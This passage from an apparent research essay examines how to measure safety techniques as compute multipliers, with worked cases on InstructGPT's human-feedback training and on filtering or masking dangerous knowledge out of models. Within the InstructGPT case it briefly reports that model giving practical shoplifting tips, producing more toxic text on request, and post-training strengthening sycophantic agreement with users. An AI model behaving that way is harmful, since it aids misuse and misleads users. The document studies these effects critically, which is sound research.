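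In 2025, Epoch AI instead used an S-shaped curve to estimate the gain from training a model to reason at length before it answers. It fitted the curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the multiplier was about 9. Across various pairs of models and benchmarks, the multipliers were between 1 and 100.

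An S-shaped curve fails near the top, where it flattens. A treated model with a nearly perfect score gets an enormous multiplier, and a small change in its score changes the multiplier greatly. Epoch AI's researchers also point out that a very large multiplier may correspond to an untreated model that nobody could train because there isn't enough text.

### Lower bounds and point estimates

Many published multipliers come from comparing two models rather than from a curve. If a small treated model beats a large untreated one, the large model's training compute divided by the small one's is a lower bound on the multiplier. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier solved more maths problems than the 175-billion-parameter version without one. Davidson and colleagues put the larger model's training compute at 26 times the smaller one's, so the verifier's multiplier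 is more than 26, but the comparison gives no upper bound.

The size of a lower bound depends on which models a developer happened to train. Prompting the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to reason step by step raised some of its scores above those of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a multiplier of more than 9. The lower bound for verifiers is higher, at 26, mostly because the gaps between model sizes differ in the two families, so it doesn't show that verifiers help more than step-by-step reasoning.

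When the small treated model does worse than the larger baseline, the ratio is an upper bound on the multiplier. Minerva with 62 billion parameters did slightly worse than PaLM with 540 billion on GSM8k and MMLU-STEM, so the multiplier for cleaned data on those tests is below 9, which fits the straight-line estimate of 5. On MATH, even the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so the multiplier is above 67. This supports a large gain on MATH, but not the more exact figure of 1,700.

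Even a lower bound can be too high if the large untreated model was trained poorly or if extra compute doesn't help on the test, as the TruthfulQA results showed can happen. A point estimate from a curve can be wrong for the same reasons, but with several untreated models a researcher can at least check for these problems.

### Compute needed and compute saved

The multiplier has two definitions. Davidson and colleagues define it as the extra compute an untreated model needs to match a treated one. Gundlach and colleagues define it as the compute a better method saves when it matches the performance of an older one. The two definitions give the same number if the curves for treated and untreated models have the same scaling exponent, and different numbers otherwise.

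To see why, take a treated and an untreated model with the same compute, and let r be the untreated model's reducible loss divided by the treated model's. The untreated curve has exponent α0 and the treated curve has exponent α1. To match the treated model, a developer adds compute along the untreated curve. To match the untreated model, the developer removes compute along the treated curve. So

extra compute needed = r^(1/α0)

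compute saved = r^(1/α1)

Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves provide a real example, with the LSTM as the untreated model and the Transformer as the treated one. The exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, their reducible losses are 2.88 and 2.26, so the ratio r is about 1.27. An LSTM would need about 37 times that compute to match the Transformer's loss, but a Transformer would need about 1/14 of it to match the LSTM's.

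The extra compute needed better indicates how long scale alone would take to deliver the benefit, but it is harder to measure. Checking the figure of 37 directly would require training an LSTM with 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, far more than Gundlach and colleagues used for any of theirs. Measuring the compute saved requires only treated models that are smaller than the untreated one. These take little compute to make if developers apply the technique after pretraining. Researchers should say which definition they use and, if they can, report both exponents so that readers can convert one measure to the other.

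### Separate models or checkpoints from one run

A single training run of one large untreated model could provide a whole baseline curve, which would save money. The run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, and each can be tested and matched to the known amount of compute used to reach it. However, the learning-rate schedule complicates this method.

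Developers usually start with a high learning rate and lower it during training, often along a cosine curve that ends at about a tenth of the peak. A high rate lets the model learn quickly but keeps its parameters moving around. As the rate drops, they settle and the loss falls further. A checkpoint from halfway through a run comes before the rate has finished dropping, so it is worse than a finished model trained with half the compute. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the best model at any given number of training steps was always the one whose schedule ended there. Researchers also can't extend the loss curve past the end of a cosine schedule, because by then the learning rate is too low for the model to improve much more.

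Suppose a treated model finishes training at 10²⁰ FLOP and the baseline consists of checkpoints from an untreated run that finishes at 10²¹. The untreated checkpoint at 10²⁰ still has a high learning rate, so the treated model will probably beat it even if the technique does nothing, and the multiplier will be above 1.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that using mid-run losses had contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice about model size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later traced the mistake mainly to other causes, such as a warm-up period that was too long for small models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends fitting scaling laws to checkpoints as well as finished models, because the extra data can make the predictions more accurate.

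That advice is about predicting the loss of one family of models, where a few imperfect points may do little harm. A multiplier compares two sets of models, and the bias cancels only if both are at the same stage of their schedules. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of training algorithms could change as the learning rate dropped, and recommended comparing only finished models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated two of their multipliers both from fitted curves and from individual training runs. For modern Transformers against older ones, the multiplier was 1.33 from the fitted curves and 2.7 from the individual runs. Against LSTMs, it was 7.9 from the curves and 5.9 from the runs. So the choice between curves and runs can change a multiplier by a factor of two, and the direction of the change varies.

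Branching every model off a single run takes less compute than training each one separately, because the models share most of their training. The main run keeps the learning rate constant, and at each compute budget a short branch decays it to produce a finished model.

### Weak baselines

Researchers tend to put more effort into their own technique than into the baseline. Work on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, shows how much this can inflate a multiplier. Developers of new optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. They fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data, used it to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match each alternative's loss, and divided that by the amount the alternative had used. No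 alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. On a small model, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a weak baseline could account for all of the speedup in some claims.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, found an even larger effect when testing a method that varies weight decay during training. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The new method had a multiplier of 1.52 when it shared settings with the old one, but 1.03 when Xin tuned each separately. The shared settings were poor for both methods but much worse for the old one. The models had only about 2 million active parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to large ones.

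Alignment research has the same weakness if a team spends weeks tuning the treated model but doesn't tune the untreated one. Prompting counts as tuning, so if careful instructions would make the untreated model safer, it should have them during the test, unless the aim is to measure the technique and the instructions together.

A baseline can also be weak because its larger models had too little training data. Davidson and colleagues' figure of more than 9 for step-by-step reasoning has this problem. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM model was undertrained for its size, so it gained less from its extra compute than it should have. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with two models of 52 and 175 billion parameters that were probably less undertrained. On seven of eight benchmarks, the multiplier was between 1.2 and 2, though part of the drop may have come from using mostly less mathematical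 tasks. On the eighth, it was 0.05 because the larger untreated model did worse than the smaller one. They called this figure meaningless, since step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score there by more than 10 points.

### Mixed families and selective benchmarks

If the treated and untreated models come from different families, the multiplier also reflects every other difference between them. Davidson and colleagues had to accept this for two of their 13 estimates. One was for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. The two models had different architectures and training data. ChatGPT's training compute was unknown, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 10, as the multiplier.

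Even models from one company may not form a clean family. Epoch AI's researchers weren't sure whether o3, a later reasoning model, was built on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-4.1. Commercial models have also usually had some safety training, so a curve through their safety scores is not a baseline for models without it.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than any of this. Cleaned data gave Minerva a multiplier of 5 on two benchmarks and 1,700 on another, so reporting only the highest figure would be very misleading. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to choose benchmarks that make their methods look good, and to make comparisons with larger models only when the results are favorable. Davidson and colleagues add to the bias themselves, because for each benchmark they generally kept the highest multiplier among all the pairs of models they could compare.

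Under those rules, a result could also be excluded for measuring fairness, alignment or safety, although TruthfulQA stayed in. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical safety gain. For future experiments, Davidson and colleagues recommend naming the benchmarks in advance, training all models compute-optimally and using the same model family with and without the technique.

### Error bars

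Errors in a multiplier are multiplicative, so a range such as "between 3 and 12" describes the uncertainty better than "plus or minus 4". One way to calculate such a range is the bootstrap, which means refitting the curve to many random samples of the models and measuring how much the multiplier varies. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for their scaling exponents, refitting 100 times with 80% of the data each time. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports an error for a similar measure, which it calls a compute ratio.

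A bootstrap can't detect a fault that all the models share, such as poor tuning. Gundlach and colleagues' fit determines the exponents to within 0.001, but they expect larger errors from tuning, irreducible loss and the choice of data. To test the effect of such errors, they changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain fell from 3,360 to 485 at one extreme and rose to 35,860 at the other.

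The number of questions in the safety test also limits precision. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.5 points, or somewhat less if both tend to fail on the same questions. If untreated models gain 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, 2.5 points is equivalent to about 3 times the compute. A measured multiplier of 3 could therefore easily be due to chance.

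Training runs vary as well, because each one starts from random parameters. Xin accounted for this by running the new and old methods in four pairs, with the same random seed within each pair. The new method did better in every pair. Its average advantage was 0.0026 bits per byte of text, with a 95% interval from 0.0018 to 0.0034, so even a multiplier as small as 1.03 could be distinguished from no effect.

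## Human feedback as a worked case, and separating safety from general capability

Davidson and colleagues estimate that human feedback gave InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, a compute multiplier of more than 3,900 at following instructions. The underlying experiment directly supports only a lower bound of about 130. Both figures come from raters' preferences, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy. On some other tests, the model's multiplier is close to 1.

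### How OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations (examples of good answers), which the models learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted each language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became standard.

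For the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prefix of worked examples to prompt it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time.

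All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The larger model had about 130 times the compute of the smaller one, which makes 130 a lower bound on the multiplier.

### From 130 to 3,900

Davidson and colleagues reached the higher figure by estimating the gains from two stages of training separately and multiplying them. Training on demonstrations improved prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in size did, from 6 to 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then improved the demonstration-trained model more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900. A footnote in the same survey uses 4 instead of 30, which gives 520.

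The 1.3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning beat the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. For the full multiplier to be 3,900, that 175-billion model would have to beat a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters. OpenAI had no GPT-3 that large, so the multiplication assumes that the 30-fold advantage of demonstrations at 6 billion parameters also holds at 175 billion. The GPT-3 family was also a weak baseline at large sizes. Its 300 billion tokens were already too little text for 175 billion parameters, and a 5-trillion-parameter model trained on the same text would waste most of its extra compute.

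The method breaks down when taken just one step further, to include prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimate that prompting alone improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Including that gain gives InstructGPT a multiplier of more than 500,000 over unprompted GPT-3, which would make a model with 1.3 billion parameters equivalent to one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. The multiplier is probably this large because raters' opinion of unprompted GPT-3 barely improved with size. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns, and they have little confidence in the combined figures.

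They estimate that the two stages together used about 0.31% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for imitation and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, or about 1.8% in total. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) Most of the difference probably comes from the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into reinforcement learning to preserve the model's other abilities. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every training episode, which would add about 1.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute if every example had the maximum length.

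### When the training target is also the test

Davidson and colleagues call the preference result "overly optimistic" because it measures what reinforcement learning was optimising. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits these scores so that

P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Reinforcement learning then raises r, and the final test asks raters which answer they prefer. GPT-3's pretraining compute, by contrast, went into predicting web text, which helps with raters' preferences only indirectly. The multiplier therefore compares training on the test's own target with training on something else.

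Ouyang and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this problem, in which the model learns the quirks of particular raters. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters they had been trained on. The criteria also changed somewhat, since raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. However, the second group came from the same contracting firms and judged the same kind of prompts. The checks show that the gain extends to new raters, but not that it extends to other measures of good behaviour.

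The choice of training examples mattered a lot. OpenAI also trained two versions of the largest GPT-3 on public collections of language tasks with instructions, one on FLAN and the other on T0, using about a million examples for each. Both did about as well as prompted GPT-3 and worse than the model trained on demonstrations, which had only about 13,000 training prompts. The public collections consisted mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

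Optimising a target can also keep raising the score on that target after other benefits have stopped. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a model on more than 200,000 prompts and tested it during training. The reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and coding improved early and then levelled off. A multiplier based on the reward would have kept growing long after one based on the mathematics and coding scores had stopped. Researchers can check for this by calculating the multiplier on a second measure of the same property that isn't used in training, and comparing the two.

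### The same model on other tests

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on public benchmarks. The multipliers below are for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Where it scored between two sizes of GPT-3, the multiplier comes from a straight line between their scores, with compute on a logarithmic axis.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
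| TruthfulQA, true answers | 31.2% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 29.7% | None (baseline doesn't rise) |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.5% | Above 130 |
| Summaries, overlap with a reference | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.214 | None (baseline flat after 6B) |
| SST, no examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 61.6% | 89.8% | 81.2% | About 48 |
| SST, 15 examples in the prompt | 84.2% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 83.8% | Just below 1 |
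| HellaSwag, no examples in the prompt | 54.9% | 67.3% | 78.1% | 55.2% | About 1.04 |

The multiplier of more than 130 that Davidson and colleagues report on TruthfulQA was already doubtful, because GPT-3's baseline score fell as the model got larger. The small InstructGPT also gave slightly fewer true answers than the small GPT-3 it was built from.

The stricter count of true and informative answers supports the claim better, but that result depends on the prompt. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT scored 24.2%, compared with 21.8% for the small GPT-3 and 26.7% for the 6-billion-parameter version. The multiplier is then only about 2.

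Davidson and colleagues also report a gain of more than 130 on two summarisation datasets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues' table gives every model the same scores on both datasets, which is probably a copying error. In any case, GPT-3 stopped improving after 6 billion parameters, so the result can't measure how much training compute the technique was equivalent to.

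In SST a model must judge whether a snippet of text is positive or negative, and in HellaSwag it must predict how an everyday scene continues. Without examples in the prompt, human feedback improved performance on SST as much as using 48 times the training compute. With 15 examples, the gain disappeared because the small GPT-3 could do the task once it had seen the format. On HellaSwag there was almost no gain even without examples. On some reading-comprehension tests the small InstructGPT did worse than the small GPT-3.

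### Dividing out general capability

If a technique makes a model more capable in general, it will also raise the many safety scores that track capability. To allow for this, a researcher can calculate one multiplier on a safety test and another on a capability test, using the same models, and divide:

R = M_safety / M_capability

If the treated model was trained with compute C, an untreated model trained with M_capability × C is equally capable, and one trained with M_safety × C is equally safe. R is therefore the factor by which the equally capable untreated model's compute would have to increase to make it as safe as the treated model. If R is 1, the technique has made the model only as safe as its added capability would predict. Published studies don't seem to report this ratio, although measuring it requires only one more baseline curve.

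Here is an invented example. With every tenfold increase in compute, untreated models gain 6 points on a safety test and 8 points on a capability test. A developer applies a technique to a model trained with 10²² FLOP, and its scores rise by 9 points and 4 points respectively. Then

M_safety = 10^(9/6) ≈ 32

M_capability = 10^(4/8) ≈ 3.2

R ≈ 10

An untreated model would need 3.2 × 10²² FLOP to be as capable as the treated one and 3.2 × 10²³ to be as safe. If the capability score had risen by 12 points instead of 4, M_capability would also be 32 and R would be 1.

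Using the ratio R requires assuming that the capability test measures the abilities that the safety score depends on. If the safety test depends on medical knowledge and the technique improves only mathematics, dividing by a mathematics multiplier removes a gain that never affected the safety score. It also requires assuming that added capability improves safety equally in treated and untreated models. R is less precise than either multiplier. If each multiplier is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, R is uncertain by a factor of nearly 5.

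A loss of capability makes the ratio larger. If M_safety is 10 and M_capability is 0.4, R is 25, which looks better than the 10 it would be with no change in capability, even though the model has become less useful. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports such a loss in Google's Gemma 3. The instruction-tuned version with 27 billion parameters scored 0.517, compared with 0.602 for the untuned version. The untuned version with 12 billion parameters scored 0.588, so the capability multiplier is below 0.44, judging by parameter count. Researchers should report both multipliers alongside the ratio.

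For InstructGPT, the ratio depends heavily on the capability test. The preference multiplier is more than 130. Dividing it by the HellaSwag multiplier of 1.04 gives a ratio above 120, but dividing it by the multiplier of 48 for SST without examples gives a lower bound of less than 3. The preference result held when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, so the capability tests should include examples too. With examples, the capability multiplier is about 1.1 on HellaSwag and just below 1 on SST, and the ratio stays above 100. Greater general capability therefore explains little of the preference gain. However, the ratio can't correct for training that optimises the preference test's own target, because that inflates only the numerator.

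### Evidence from later models

Controlling for general capability matters more for some later models. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared tuned and untuned versions of eight models ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on the Math-500 test from 29.0% to 67.2%. The untuned 70-billion-parameter version scored 52.6%, so a small tuned model beat an untuned one 23 times its size on a test unrelated to safety. But the small tuned model also beat the tuned 70-billion-parameter version (59.8%), which suggests that these models differ in more than size.

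At the largest sizes, the gain on Math-500 mostly disappeared. Tuning raised the score of Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, from 93.8% to 94.2%, but under a different automatic grader the score fell by 0.4 points. On clinical calculations, tuning lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 51.7% to 44.9%. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The comparison somewhat favours the untuned models, because Munjal and colleagues gave them a sampling method that deliberately tries different opening words, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling.

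Other researchers have kept the post-training fixed and varied the size of the model. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same reward model, the average gain from RLHF on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already noted that larger models start with higher scores and so have less to gain from the same reward model. In *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025), by contrast, a preference-training step added 1 to 2 points on Math-500 whether the model had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

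A smaller gain in points doesn't necessarily mean a smaller multiplier. If untreated models also improve less with each tenfold increase in compute at the larger size, the multiplier could be the same at both sizes. None of these experiments includes the untreated curve needed to check this. Small models may also be a poor guide to larger ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of post-training methods at 3 billion parameters or fewer didn't predict the ranking at 7 billion.

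The amount of feedback also affects the multiplier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that, with enough optimisation, the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million would increase the gain by only about 32%. If baseline performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, that increase would turn a multiplier of 10 into about 21. The experiments used simulated preferences, so the law may not hold for human raters.

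A single scaling law covering both pretraining and post-training would avoid the doubtful multiplication behind the figure of 3,900. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one for reasoning tasks, with model size, pretraining tokens and reinforcement-learning compute as inputs. The law can predict the score for any combination of these without a new training run, although its predictions are less certain beyond the tested range. At low budgets, extra pretraining was the better use of compute, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget. A similar law for a safety score would show how much pretraining could replace a given amount of human feedback. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted one, or to have repeated the InstructGPT comparison on a safety test with a full baseline curve.

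### Alignment or usability?

Ouyang and colleagues define an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, which makes following instructions part of alignment. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, defends a similar view in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He argues that models that have only been pretrained are hard to use because they aren't trying to help, and that standard benchmarks largely miss this problem. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without alignment training.

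The SST results suggest that the small GPT-3 already had the ability and that human feedback made it available without examples. This is valuable to customers, but it makes a model safer only if the abilities are harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the largest GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, while InstructGPT gave practical tips. When a prompt asked for biased and offensive text, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.51, about twice GPT-3's 0.26. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but this gain cannot be expressed as a compute multiplier because GPT-3 did not become less toxic as it got larger.

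Training for approval may also conflict with honesty, since people can prefer answers that agree with them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared a model before and after post-training. Post-training barely changed how the model retrieved answers, but it more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early components that carry the user's stated opinion. Such a change could easily go undetected in a capability test and might raise the model's score on a preference test.

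Helping users is a reasonable part of alignment, but a multiplier for following instructions is weak evidence of honesty or resistance to misuse. It may not even hold for other instructions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters, 8.7% at 6.7 billion and 38.5% at 175 billion. InstructGPT scored 2.5%, 5.4% and 35.6% at the same sizes. On a straight-line estimate, InstructGPT's multipliers were about 1.4, 0.5 and 0.7.

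## Removing dangerous knowledge as a worked case

Untreated models learn more about weapons and hacking as their training compute grows, so the baseline curve for dangerous knowledge rises steadily, unlike the curves for many safety metrics. A technique that removes this knowledge leaves a model no better in that domain than an untreated model trained with less compute. The compute slowdown is the treated model's training compute divided by the untreated model's. The most striking published slowdown is about 7,000, but it was probably extrapolated, and it is a poor estimate of the compute an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

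### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to delete text about it from the pretraining data. Developers usually delete whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any skill at building weapons, so the forget domain was medicine, as a stand-in. The retain domain included closely related subjects such as biology. They counted virology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health or psychiatry.

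Only about 23% of documents in the training text, a collection of educational web pages, contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore has to let some medical text through or discard a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those documents weren't medical.

To label single tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can partly interpret. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They trained a small classifier on a sample of these labels and used it to label the rest of the text.

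The experiments used two kinds of token filtering. *Masking* lets the model read medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the slowdown on medical text was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

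On one of the medical exams given to the largest models, the token-filtered and document-filtered models both scored close to chance, despite the huge difference in their slowdowns. Exam scores can't fall much below chance, but loss can keep rising, so loss is better for distinguishing strong removal from very strong removal. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly between a tenth and a twentieth as often as the untreated model, and one of them attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

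Token filtering did little damage to the retain domain. It slightly lowered exam scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did when both damaged medicine equally. However, stricter filters raised the loss on all text.

Removing medical knowledge didn't make the models harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the untreated model did, without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

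The slowdown is sensitive to how accurately and how early developers filter the training data. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate reduced the slowdown considerably. Delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### Checking the figure of 7,000

The paper isn't consistent about what the slowdown means. The caption of its opening chart describes the compute that a filtered model would need to match an untreated one. The main text and an appendix describe the reverse, the compute with which an untreated model would be as bad as the filtered one. The appendix defines the relative slowdown as

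C_b / C_f

where C_f is the filtered model's compute and C_b is the baseline compute that gives the same loss. This ratio is below 1 whenever the filter works, so the figure of 7,000 must be its reciprocal, C_f / C_b.

The two readings give different numbers here because Rathi and Radford found a smaller scaling exponent for filtered models than for untreated ones on medical text. If the filtered models' exponent were half the untreated models', for example, a filtered model would need 7,000², or 49 million, times as much compute to match the untreated one. The 7,000 figure is therefore the factor by which an untreated model's compute could be cut before it did only as well as the filtered one. Making up the difference by training longer on filtered text would take a much larger factor.

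The other thing to check is whether the baseline curve reaches far enough down. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

By this estimate, the largest model took about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train and the smallest about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, 870 times less. A slowdown of 7,000 puts the matching baseline at 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about an eighth of the smallest model's compute. The paper's list of model settings also includes a 13-million-parameter model, which would need only about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and would bring the match within range, but the text mentions it only as the basis for a deliberately weak classifier. Unless that model was also part of the baseline, the figure of 7,000 comes from extending the curve beyond the models measured. The figure of 30 for document filtering doesn't require extending the curve, because it corresponds to an untreated model with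 about 330 million parameters.

Rathi and Radford joined their baseline points with straight lines on logarithmic axes of loss and compute. Because some loss is irreducible, the true curve should get steeper towards small budgets, so extending a straight line in that direction would overstate the slowdown a little. An eightfold extension is short compared with the 10,000-fold extension behind Minerva's multiplier on MATH, and the order of magnitude may well be right. If the smallest baseline model had 61 million parameters, the measurements directly support only a slowdown of more than about 870-fold.

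Loss may also exaggerate the model's ignorance. A model not trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities, even where it could have worked out which one came next. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this makes loss a somewhat unfair test, so they added the exams and health questions. The model's poor results on those tests show that much of its ignorance is real, but they can't confirm a factor of 7,000.

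### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Every filter misses some text, and the model learns from whatever gets through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained on all the text but steered the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the network, which they then deleted. Their method, selective gradient masking, relies on gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter. In their main experiment, where the unwanted knowledge was biology, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every layer. Training depended on the label of the text:

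- Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters, because the gradients for all the others were set to zero.
- A sample of text labelled as something else ran through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest learned to work without them.
- All other text trained the whole network in the normal way.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved parameters to zero.

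The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved part of the network starts to specialise early, and unlabelled biology text then tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This measure is like a compute slowdown, but in units of training data.

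For the biology experiment, they trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Four untreated models with 34 to 254 million parameters provided the baseline curve. The results are *compute penalties*, the percentage by which baseline compute would have to fall to match the treated model's loss. A penalty of p is equivalent to a slowdown of 1/(1 − p), shown in brackets.

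| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% (20) | 7% (1.1) | −10% (0.9) |
| Strict filter | 96% (25) | 67% (3.0) | −15% (0.9) |
| Gradient masking | 99% (100) | 38% (1.6) | 5% (1.05) |

The filtered models got better at general knowledge because they spent the same compute on the remaining text.

Percentages make the methods look more alike than they are. A 99% penalty is five times the slowdown of a 95% penalty. Because of rounding, a penalty reported as 99% could be a slowdown of anywhere from 67-fold to 200-fold. The baseline models cover only a 56-fold range of compute, which includes the filters' slowdowns but not gradient masking's.

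Dividing the slowdown on biology by the slowdown on related subjects shows how selective each method is, much as the ratio R did for human feedback. This ratio is about 62 for gradient masking, 19 for the weak filter and 8 for the strict one. Even if the slowdown for gradient masking were 67, its ratio would be about 41. The strict filter has the lowest ratio because it removes hardly any more biology than the weak one but much more of the related subjects.

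Shilov and colleagues also guarded against the problem with loss described above. Before measuring loss, they fitted a small correction to how readily each model predicts each token. This would restore much of the score of a model that merely avoided biological words, but not of one that didn't know the subject. Their slowdown estimates are therefore more conservative than estimates based on raw loss.

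A developer might want to keep the version with the reserved part intact, such as for vetted medical researchers. With the standard settings, that version had learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85% even before the deletion. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30% but made the deletion less effective. The penalty after deletion was 88%, which reduced the slowdown from about 100-fold to about 8-fold.

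### GRAM and the compute ratio

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for giving different users different versions of one model. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive domain. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the shared parameters learn from them only part of the time. On general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared parameters work well with or without it. Deleting a module later removes most of what the model learned about its domain. With four modules, a single training run allows 16 combinations.

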